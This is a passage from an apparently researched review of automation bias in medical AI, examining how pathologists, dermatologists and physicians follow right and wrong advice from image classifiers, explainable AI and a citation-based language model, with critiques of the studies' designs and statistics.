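The missing control also affects the regression. Suppose a patch contains 60% tumour cells and a reader first estimates 45%. On a second look, she says 57% without considering the AI's estimate of 62%. She has moved 12 of the 17 points towards the AI, an apparent weight of 0.71, only because her second estimate was better. Readers who start well below the truth tend to get closer to it the next time, and therefore closer to any reasonably accurate AI estimate. This probably inflates the weight of 0.74 for good advice more than the 0.30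 for poor advice.

The same doubt applies to changes in reliance. Hurried readers are probably less consistent, and the reliance measure counts movement of their estimates in either direction, so it could rise under a countdown even if the AI had no more influence. Experienced readers could likewise score lower on reliance just because their estimates vary less. A better design would have randomly assigned half of the readers to repeat the task without AI.

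A Swiss study gives some idea of how much of the change in estimates is due to the AI. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, asked 69 pathologists at an online seminar to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in ten images of bowel cancer, then showed them the images again with an AI's estimate. The AI was off by only about 4 points on average. The pathologists changed 477 of their 690 estimates, and 71% of the changes brought them closer to the reference. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates for an image shrank from 52 points to 28 on average, which ordinary inconsistency would not explain.

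That study also had no washout or second unassisted reading, but its results for one image are strong evidence that a wrong AI figure can shift a whole group's estimates. The reference was 73% and the AI said 65%. The pathologists' mean estimate fell from 75.8% to 69.1%, a shift that is unlikely to be chance in a group that large. The mean ended up about one point further from the reference, but individual estimates were closer to it overall because the most extreme ones had become less extreme. The more experienced Swiss pathologists did not differ detectably from the others in how much they changed their answers, unlike the readers in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment.

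### When the AI agrees with a reader's mistake

An induced error can occur only when the reader was initially right. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same 28 readers' answers to look for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They studied what happens when a reader is already wrong and the AI makes a similar mistake.

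The researchers selected readings in which both the first and the assisted estimates were more than 5 percentage points from the reference. In 78 of them, the AI was also wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the reader's first estimate. Suppose the reference is 30%, the reader estimates 45% and the AI estimates 50%. The AI's estimate seems to confirm the reader's, although both are much too high. The comparison group was 139 readings in which the AI was more than 15 points from the reader's first estimate.

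When the AI's mistake resembled the reader's, the regression weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.25 for the reader's own estimate. When the AI disagreed with the reader, the weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the reader's estimate. Readers were more confident when the AI agreed with them, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

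The difference in weights only weakly supports this. When the AI's estimate is close to the reader's, it is hard to tell from a regression which one she followed. The estimated weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true weight could well be 0.43 or lower.

The selection of readings also favours the researchers' conclusion. Suppose the reference is 30%, a reader first estimates 60% and the AI estimates 31%. The analysis excludes her reading if she adopts the AI's figure, because her final answer is then nearly right, but includes it if she moves only to 55%. The comparison group therefore lost the readings in which people had followed good advice most closely, which lowered the AI's apparent weight. The group with shared mistakes lost no such readings, because following the AI there always led to a wrong answer.

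Even if the pattern is real, confirmation bias may not be needed to explain it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* says earlier studies consistently found that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own estimate, but it questions whether the methods used could establish this. Such a habit would apply to right and wrong estimates alike.

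Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, but they base this on a different calculation. For every point between the AI's figure and the reader's first estimate, the final answer was 0.65 points from the AI's figure without the countdown and 0.56 with it. A reader would produce the same numbers if she always moved 35% of the way towards the AI's figure without the countdown and 44% with it, however close its figure was to her own. The researchers acknowledge that such fixed weights can create this relationship, so they also compared the two groups of readings, but they did not repeat that comparison for time pressure. The drop from 0.65 to 0.56 may therefore just reflect the greater reliance on AI that they had already found under the countdown.

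The difference in confidence could matter more in practice. Readers can reasonably feel surer when a second opinion agrees with theirs, but the agreement is misleading if the AI tends to make the same mistakes as people. When both are wrong, the case does not count as an induced error, but it can still do harm if the added confidence stops the reader from checking. Dufraing and colleagues recommend taking extra care with estimates near a test's threshold and discussing them with the molecular laboratory, but a pathologist may not think that necessary once the AI has agreed with her.

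## Whether explanations help dermatologists judge melanoma advice

A dermatologist who sees only the label "melanoma" cannot check how the AI arrived at it. Explainable AI also gives reasons for its label, which she could compare with the image before deciding whether to accept it. Two studies led from the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg tested such software on the choice between melanoma and nevus. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose the same images alone, with an AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists. Explanations made clinicians somewhat more confident and more inclined to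 agree with the AI, but neither study shows that explanations helped them spot its mistakes.

### Named features instead of a heatmap

The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, 17 of which used images as explanations, most often Grad-CAM heatmaps. With a heatmap, the dermatologist has to guess what mattered in the marked area. If it highlights the lower left of a mole and she finds irregular streaks there, she will probably assume that the streaks were the reason, but the classifier may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and warn that it invites confirmation bias.

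The researchers' own system names the features it detects. They listed ten features typical of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and eight typical of nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the true diagnoses, marked these features on 3,611 images from HAM10000, the collection used in Vienna. The researchers then trained a network to recognise the features, penalising it when it relied on areas the dermatologists had not outlined.

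The system scores each feature separately and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. The screen lists the detected features, with "strong evidence" for those that score above 0.7 and "some evidence" for the others. For each strong feature, it also outlines the part of the image that most influenced the score. The outline is a simplified heatmap. Dermatologists who advised the team had complained that coloured overlays hid the lesion. Naming features did not reduce the system's accuracy, which was 81%, compared with 80% for a similar network that predicted the diagnosis directly.

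A dermatologist can check the features an AI identifies to explain its diagnosis. If it marks black dots where she sees none, she has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But some nevi have two melanoma features. The AI will classify such a nevus as a melanoma, and she will find both features where it outlined them. Checking this accurate explanation makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

The explanations for nevi were less useful. The most common was "melanoma simulator", because one of the annotating dermatologists had chosen it for most nevi. The term means a nevus that resembles a melanoma, so it gives the reader little reason to call the lesion a nevus.

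### Accuracy, confidence and trust in the 2024 study

The 116 participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each saw 15 images, one of which was a repeat. In the first phase, they diagnosed the images without AI, named the features behind each diagnosis and outlined those features. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the AI's diagnosis, and after at least two more weeks they saw them with both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation. Each time they could answer "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)".

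Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that readers diagnosed correctly. The breakdown by diagnosis and treatment comes from a 2023 preprint with the same title by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues.

| Measure | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
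| Nevi diagnosed as nevus | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the reader would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi the reader would remove | 42.4% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Mean trust in the AI (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised readers' accuracy by 6.1 percentage points (p < 0.0001). Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With the explanation, readers recognised more melanomas but fewer nevi, so they may simply have chosen "melanoma" more readily. The explanation brought no visible benefit to decisions about removing lesions, which matter more to the patient than the label. Readers would have removed practically the same share of melanomas as with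 the diagnosis alone, and slightly more of the harmless nevi.

Confidence followed a similar pattern, rising by 0.86 points with the diagnosis and by another 0.26 with the explanation. The paper reports that the explanation increased confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, but the mean scores rose by less than 4%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. If a reader's score goes from 4 to 6 on one image and from 6 to 4 on another, the changes are +50% and −33%, which average to a rise of about 8% even though her mean score is the same.

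The trust scores partly measure whether readers agreed with the AI. Readers gave it an average trust score of 7.55 when its diagnosis matched theirs and 4.8 when it did not. Agreement rose by 2.4 percentage points with the explanation, and that increase alone would account for about a quarter of the 0.24-point rise in trust. Trust was almost the same whether or not the AI had strong evidence for any feature (6.95 and 6.96), so readers made as little use of this signal as some of the French pathologists made of confidence scores.

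Chanda and colleagues suggest that the higher trust may lead clinicians to adopt such systems. That is plausible, but adoption helps patients only if clinicians trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. The paper does not report trust separately for right and wrong advice.

### Following the AI when it was wrong

In the paper, readers agreed with wrong advice in 63.0% of cases with the diagnosis alone and 67.9% with the explanation. The average difference was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the increase may be due to chance. The interval also suggests that the hoped-for reduction in agreement with wrong advice could be only about one point at most, while an increase could be much larger.

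Agreement with right advice also rose, though the paper does not give the figures. If the AI was wrong on 19% of the images, as its 81% accuracy suggests, the published averages imply that this agreement rose from about 80% to 82%. Following the AI more often would then add one or two right diagnoses and about one wrong one per 100 readings. Readers seem to have become slightly more likely to follow advice in general, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues reanalysed these data together with three datasets from outside medicine and also found no clear sign that explanations improved this ability.

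These percentages don't measure how often wrong advice caused errors, because some readers who agreed with it had probably made the same mistake in the first phase. The paper does not separate these readers from those who gave up a right answer. In a survey of 223 dermatologists, Küper used two measures that make this distinction. Relative AI reliance is roughly the share of a reader's mistakes that right advice corrects, and relative self-reliance is the share of right answers the reader keeps when the advice is wrong. An explanation that helped readers judge advice would raise at least one measure without lowering the other.

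Average accuracy cannot replace such measures, because the AI is usually right. In an invented example, an AI correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 images. When a reader sees only the AI's diagnosis, she follows 64 of the 80 correct diagnoses and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 74 images right. When she also sees an explanation, she follows 68 correct diagnoses but rejects only 8 wrong ones, so she gets 76 right. Her accuracy improves even though she follows 12 wrong diagnoses instead of 10.

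### What the eye movements showed

The eye-tracking study had no unassisted phase. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. A webcam recorded the eye movements of 51 dermatologists, and a more precise eye-tracking device recorded those of the other 25.

Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). On 16 images, that is less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues suggest that this study found a significant gain, unlike the earlier one, because the classifier was more accurate (86.5% on its test images), the screen showed only the feature with the highest confidence, and readers did not have to rate their confidence and trust.

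The new classifier also had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the diagnosis no longer followed from counting features. The feature on the screen may therefore have had little to do with the diagnosis, and readers had no way of knowing this. An example screen in an earlier version of the paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), presents the feature as the reason for the diagnosis.

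The researchers measured effort by counting fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point:

| | Reader agreed with the AI | Reader disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 14.2 fixations | 19.6 fixations |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 fixations | 22.7 fixations |

Fixations averaged about 0.3 seconds, so disagreement with the AI was associated with less than two seconds of extra looking. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as deeper engagement with cases where the reader and the AI differ. The AI's contradiction may have prompted a closer look, but difficult images could also cause both longer looking and more disagreement. When shown the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, dermatologists made slightly more fixations on images they disagreed about with one another (correlation 0.14).

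The additional fixations in the explanation phase are also hard to interpret. The explanation added text and outlines to the screen, and looking at these requires fixations whether or not the dermatologist checks them against the lesion. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, which the researchers attribute to more efficient searching, but a careless search could also produce fewer fixations.

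The main difficulty in studying automation bias here is that dermatologists saw the image and the AI's diagnosis together, so the study has no record of what they would have answered without the AI. If a dermatologist first thought "nevus", correctly, and then accepted the AI's wrong label of "melanoma", the study counts her reading as agreement. Induced errors are therefore mixed in with the easy cases in which reader and AI were both right, and the average number of fixations doesn't measure how carefully readers checked before deferring to the AI.

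In its only sentence on cases where the AI was wrong, the paper reports no significant difference between the two phases. That sentence is in a passage on fixations, so it may refer to eye movements instead of diagnoses.

The 25 dermatologists with the eye-tracking device contributed 400 readings in each phase. According to the published totals, they agreed with the AI in 342 readings without the explanation and 355 with it, an increase of 13. Their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or nine more correct diagnoses. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, each additional agreement with correct advice added a correct diagnosis, and each additional agreement with incorrect advice removed one. The 13 additional agreements must therefore have been 11 with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. These numbers are too small to show that explanations increase over-reliance, but the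 group's accuracy improved only because they accepted more of the AI's correct diagnoses, while they rejected slightly fewer of its mistakes.

### The same order for every reader

In both studies, every reader went through the phases in the same order and saw the images in the same sequence. Any effect of the explanation is therefore mixed with the effects of repetition, since readers may get better with practice, learn how much to rely on the AI, or lose interest.

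Chanda and colleagues argue that dermatologists probably don't remember the images well enough for the first viewing to influence the second. They cite experiments in which physicians were poor at recognising images they had seen before, though those images came from radiology. But a dermatologist who recognises none of the lesions may still do better the second time because she is used to the task and has seen how the AI performs.

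Practice could explain why the two studies had different results. Readers in the eye-tracking study got the explanations on their second viewing of the images, whereas readers in the 2024 study got them on their third, when further practice probably helped less. The gain was only 2.8 percentage points, so a modest practice effect could account for all of it.

Repetition could also have affected how readers dealt with wrong advice. In the explanation phase of both studies, readers were seeing the AI's diagnosis of each lesion for the second time, and some may have accepted advice they had rejected before. The rise from 63.0% to 67.9% in the 2024 study may therefore not be an effect of the explanation. The first two phases of that study also differed in more than the AI's diagnosis. In the first phase, readers used different software and had to name and outline features, which took up to 30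 minutes instead of 10 to 12.

Showing half of the readers the explanation first would have balanced these influences, and showing another group the plain diagnosis twice would have made it possible to measure them.

### Reasons a reader can check and reasons that persuade

There is some evidence that dermatologists compare the AI's reasons with their own. In the 2024 study, the researchers measured the overlap between the features a reader had named in the first phase and those the AI named, on a scale from 0 to 1:

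overlap = 2 × shared features / (features named by the reader + features named by the AI)

If the reader and the AI each name two features and have one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. When both diagnosed melanoma, the average overlap was 0.46, and readers trusted the AI more when the overlap was greater (correlation 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative, possibly because many readers did not accept "melanoma simulator" as a reason.

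Advocates of explanations hope for this selective trust, but the correlation is weak and includes only cases in which the dermatologist and the AI agreed. They can also share reasons and both be wrong, since the same features can mislead both.

Readers probably need to know the features well to check them. In the 2024 study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanation (correlation 0.2), and those who rarely used dermoscopy became less accurate. The eye-tracking study found no such relation with years of practice. The earlier version of that paper reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points for the 22 dermatologists with more than ten years' experience, compared with more than two points in each less experienced group. Both results may be right, because years of practice and familiarity with dermoscopic terms are different things.

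Explanations can also be useful beyond individual diagnoses. In the Vienna study, heatmaps gave the researchers a clue to teach to students. But the study's readers gained nothing from seeing similar images with known diagnoses, which is another way to explain a classification.

Explanations can persuade people whether or not the diagnosis is right. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while the physicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13%, more than any other kind, as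 Xu reports in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But they also misled lay people when the AI was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Wrong advice misled the experienced physicians much less than the lay participants, so it may also mislead dermatologists less than the lay results suggest. But according to MIT IMES, clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. This is evidence against the idea that explanations help trained people use advice, although primary care physicians are less familiar with skin disease than dermatologists.

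*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations led doctors and medical students to over-rely on AI advice. Its 85 participants each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI that gave a written explanation, a visual one, both or none. The Heidelberg explanations also included text, but it consisted of short standard phrases tied to a marked spot on the lesion, which are easier to check than free text. Citations offer another way to check an AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians saw a language model's answers with citations, some of them wrong.

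The timing of the advice may matter as well as its content. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's suggestion before participants had formed their own opinion made results worse when the suggestion was wrong. In both Heidelberg studies, the AI's diagnosis appeared with the image.

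## Later dermatology studies of broad classifiers and language models

The dermatologists in the two Heidelberg studies chose only between melanoma and nevus. A rash can have dozens of causes, and when an AI covers many of them, automation bias could become weaker or stronger. Doctors working alone are right less often on such cases, so wrong advice can turn fewer correct diagnoses into errors, and doctors may find it easier to dismiss an unlikely disease from a long list. But a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis also has little reason to reject the AI's. Advice can now also come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which can give reasons and sources for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

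### One suggestion among hundreds of diagnoses

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. They used 364 photographs of 46 diseases, mostly inflammatory-looking conditions such as eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The physicians did not know which diseases would appear. They typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood, using a text box that autocompleted names from a list of 445. If the AI's diagnosis was not among theirs, the website then showed it as a suggestion, which they could ignore, add to their list or make their leading diagnosis. After every case, the website showed the reference diagnosis.

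The researchers randomly gave each physician one of two AI systems, without revealing its accuracy. One was a working neural network that was right on 47% of the images. To simulate a better future system, they created the other by replacing 65% of the network's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The table shows the results with the 47% system for the eight diseases that made up most of the images.

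| | Dermatologists | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, alone | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with the AI | 36% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, alone | 37% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, with the AI | 60% | 47% |

With the 84% system, primary care physicians got the leading diagnosis right in about 31% of cases, more often than dermatologists did alone.

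Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct leading diagnoses by only 1.2 percentage points in both groups. This entire drop must come from physicians adopting the wrong suggestion, because they could only keep their leading diagnosis or replace it with the AI's. If physicians were as accurate on these images as on the others, dermatologists abandoned about 4% of their correct diagnoses and primary care physicians about 9%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because people also tend to struggle with images that an AI gets wrong, but they would still be well below the 39% in the German melanoma experiment.

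Several features of the experiment may explain the difference. The network had only nine categories, the eight main diseases and "other". When its output was "other", the software suggested a random disease, so some wrong suggestions were probably as implausible as the random labels in Vienna. Physicians could also add a doubtful suggestion to their list without giving up their leading diagnosis, and the feedback after each case showed them how often the AI was wrong. Groh and colleagues did not test these features separately.

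Physicians were more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion when all three of their own diagnoses were wrong. In such cases, dermatologists put the AI's wrong suggestion first 10% of the time and primary care physicians 14%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't affect accuracy, but the patient might get a different unsuitable treatment.

The comparison between the two systems also shows that a better record makes an AI more persuasive. On the 236 images where both systems gave the same answer, dermatologists changed their lists in 40% of cases with the 47% system and in 47% with the 84% system. For primary care physicians, the figures were 54% and 61%. Assignment was random, so the difference must come from what the physicians had seen of the system on other images. The paper doesn't separate right suggestions from wrong ones here, so it is unclear whether physicians were also more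 likely to accept the better system's mistakes.

When the button for replacing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom of the page rather than the top, physicians used it 9 percentage points less often and added the suggestion lower on their list instead. Their leading diagnoses were correct less often, by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care physicians. These drops are about as large as the gain from the 47% system.

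### Light and dark skin

Many skin diseases look different on dark skin. The ring-shaped rash of Lyme disease, for example, is red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Without AI, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were right 5 percentage points less often on dark skin than on light skin. For primary care physicians, the difference was 3 points.

The 47% system was about equally accurate on dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%) for the eight main diseases. Its suggestions still widened the accuracy gap between skin tones among primary care physicians by another 5 points (p = 0.008). Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists.

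An AI that is equally accurate on both skin tones can still widen the gap in physicians' accuracy if they make better use of it on light skin. Suppose a physician misses 100 cases on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and the AI suggests the right diagnosis for 40 of each. If she accepts 20 of those suggestions on light skin but only 12 on dark skin, she gains eight more right diagnoses on light skin than on dark. Groh and colleagues suspect that generalists know too little about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. They did not test this, but it fits their finding that primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin when working alone, counting all three diagnoses.

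Xu and colleagues, who compared explanations for lay people and primary care physicians, found the opposite tendency. Their AI was right on about 79% of the physicians' images, and with its help the gap between skin tones among physicians shrank from 4.6 points to 2.9. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the narrowing may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues say the gap in the earlier experiment also shrank with the 84% system, and suggest that the AI's accuracy determines whether it reduces or increases the disparity. If so, a hospital would have to test physicians while they use the AI to judge its fairness, because the AI's own error rates on each skin tone would not be enough.

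### PanDerm and DermINO

Newer classifiers often start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of images that researchers can adapt to many tasks. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes PanDerm, which was trained on more than two million skin images. In the test with pigmented lesions, the least skilled clinicians gained the most. PanDerm's developers also tested it on photographs of 128 skin conditions, with 37 readers who each gave three diagnoses per case for up to 50 cases. The right diagnosis was among the three in 54% of cases without PanDerm and 63.4% with it.

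Less specialised readers again changed their diagnoses more often and improved more. The 17 generalists, mostly general practitioners and junior doctors, changed their diagnoses in 28.6% of cases, and their accuracy rose by 16.5 percentage points. The 20 dermatologists and dermatology trainees changed theirs in 12.9% of cases, and their accuracy rose by 10.3 points. Both gains are larger than the overall gain of 9.4 points, probably because the researchers averaged the two groups' gains over conditions instead of readers.

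PanDerm alone still did better than the readers it assisted, scoring 3.6 out of 4 for its leading diagnosis compared with their 3.08. The developers attribute this to clinicians taking up advice selectively, which they consider a healthy balance, but the scores don't support that interpretation. Readers who chose well between their own answers and the AI's would have scored at least as high as the AI. These readers evidently rejected a good deal of correct advice. The published results don't separate correct advice from incorrect advice, so they don't show whether the readers were any better at rejecting mistakes.

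Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DermINO*, looked at what happened when their model was wrong. They gave 23 dermatology image specialists, with an average of three years' experience, 20 seconds to diagnose each of 119 dermoscopic images. The specialists chose among five skin cancers and precancerous growths for 80 images, and between two scalp diseases, psoriasis and seborrhoeic dermatitis, for the other 39. Two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the AI's predictions, and their accuracy rose from 73.66% to about 91%. The AI alone reached 95.79%.

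The researchers report that participants were also more likely to make errors on the cases the model got wrong, because they tended to follow its suggestions. They give no figures for this, and the evidence can't be extensive. An accuracy of 95.79% on 119 images means that the AI was wrong on five, so the 23 readers made 115 readings with wrong advice. If some of the five images were unusually hard, many readers would have misdiagnosed them even without the AI.

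Readers also made mistakes when the AI was right. They made about 250 mistakes with its help, but it gave wrong advice in only 115 readings, so at least about 135 mistakes occurred when its advice was correct. The paper reports that clinicians at every level of experience improved, but it does not break down over-reliance by experience.

### A language model with citations

The most detailed evidence on advice from language models comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August 2026 by a team from the same Heidelberg centre as the studies of explanations. The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each participant answered 16 text-based multiple-choice questions from a pool of 320, taken from medical exam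 collections. Most questions concerned diagnosis or treatment. One asked about two forms of rosacea, a disease that reddens the face.

The AI, called CORA, searches European treatment guidelines and a standard textbook for relevant passages. It then checks whether it has found enough and, if not, repeats the search up to twice with a better query. A language model receives the ten most relevant passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used. For this study, the researchers used Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers so that patient data stay there.

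In this sequential design, the physician saw CORA's answer together with the cited passages. Before she could keep or revise her own answer, she had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer, even if she thought that answer was wrong. The invitation did not mention that some of the AI's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper make it possible to work out how the 736 readings divide by who was right:

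| Physician alone | AI | Readings | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

With the AI's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the AI was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, but only 17 of these changes followed wrong advice. In the other six, the AI had agreed with the physician's right answer.

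Chanda, Wies and colleagues measure the "false reliance" in their title through relative self-reliance, the share of right answers that physicians kept after wrong advice. It was 64.6% (31 of 48), so the physicians gave up 35% of these answers, which is between the estimates of 30% for the Stanford pathologists and 39% for the German dermatologists. They also followed right advice in only 110 of the 171 cases where it could have corrected them, which is why they remained less accurate than the AI, at 87.5%.

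### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

The physicians' judgement of the citations was closely linked to what they did next.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer corrected after right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right answer given up after wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

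The physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of them saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others. But physicians who believed that a citation supported the answer followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question.

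Physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer usually rejected its mistakes, but they also rejected many of its right answers. They kept 23 of their 25 right answers that the AI contradicted, but failed to correct 33 of their 50 wrong answers when the AI was right. AI answers with poor citations were still more often right than wrong.

The study doesn't establish that the citations caused the errors. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so finding the answer convincing may have led them to rate the passages more generously, rather than the reverse. No group saw the answers without citations, and the figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 readings. However, there is some experimental support from another study, cited by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, in which citations raised non-experts' stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random.

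They also argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, which assumes the exam's answer key was always right. If the key was out of date on a question, a current guideline might contradict it, and a physician who switched to the AI's answer would have been right. Only 15 induced errors followed apparent support, so a few such questions would affect the result.

Accuracy improved at every level of experience, but the paper doesn't report how often physicians at each level gave up right answers after wrong advice, so it is unclear whether experience protected them. The study tested no safeguard other than the citations. The researchers propose warnings when the search has found little, labels that distinguish proof from mere relevance, and a compulsory check before a doctor revises her answer. The check may help less than they hope, because physicians in the study already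 had to assess every passage before they could change an answer. The researchers also cite a trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy despite their training in AI.

In practice, wrong advice could be much more common than in this experiment. The researchers only used questions for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original collection. They also tested the AI without physicians on questions from recent case reports, which it had to answer in its own words. On these questions, the same language model was right only 62% of the time with CORA's search, and GPT-5, a stronger model, 80.5%. The latest models probably do better, but case reports are closer than exam questions to the puzzling cases for which a doctor might want help.

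*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that language models that can process images did much worse on photographs from real consultations than on public test sets, mostly because they missed or misdescribed features of the skin. Notes from the referring doctor improved their accuracy, but the models often relied too heavily on notes that were incomplete or misleading. If a doctor asks such a model for advice and her notes contain a mistake, the model may repeat it, and she could take that as independent confirmation.

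### Lists, percentages and written arguments

These experiments suggest that a list, a percentage and a written argument each influence readers differently, though none compared all three under the same conditions.

A list can include a disease that the doctor had not considered without requiring her to abandon her own diagnosis. The AI helped physicians mostly in this way in the experiment by Groh and colleagues, where the share of lists containing the right diagnosis rose far more than the share of leading diagnoses that were right. Lists were also longer with the AI, and the average number of wrong diagnoses in them rose from 1.40 to 1.58 for dermatologists and from 1.55 to 1.72 for primary care physicians. In a clinic, an extra wrong entry might lead to an unnecessary test, but the experiment did not follow cases that far.

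Percentages can show the AI's confidence in its answer, which affected readers in Vienna. A full set of percentages also ranks the possible diagnoses, so a doctor who sees her own diagnosis in second place has some reason to keep it.

A written justification draws the reader's attention to particular features of an image. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, to justify in writing whatever diagnosis their classifier had produced. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. The description was accurate, but it made the wrong diagnosis more believable.

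Lay people judged moles first alone and then with the AI, or in the reverse order. When they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if the AI was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. When they also saw the written explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong. The larger fall with the explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

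The reasons for this are less certain. Xu and colleagues propose that fluent prose gives readers an illusion of understanding, and that a phrase such as "irregular border" changes how they see an ambiguous edge, but they did not measure either effect. They also acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have produced a confident tone, so the same arguments might have been less persuasive if worded more cautiously.

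Wrong advice hardly changed the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians, whatever form it took. Xu told MIT IMES that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. But these physicians had very little accuracy to lose, since they got the leading diagnosis right in only 11.5% of cases when working alone. Each saw about two or three wrong predictions, or roughly 380 in all. If their usual accuracy applied to those images, they would have got about 44 right without the AI, or 11 for each of the four forms of advice. That is too few to detect even a fairly strong effect. Accuracy also would not have changed if wrong advice moved a physician from one wrong diagnosis to another.

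A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence that training helps. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But written explanations also had a downside for physicians. When the AI's advice came before their own diagnosis, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose most with written explanations, by 19 percentage points.

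## When gains from right advice outweigh losses from wrong advice

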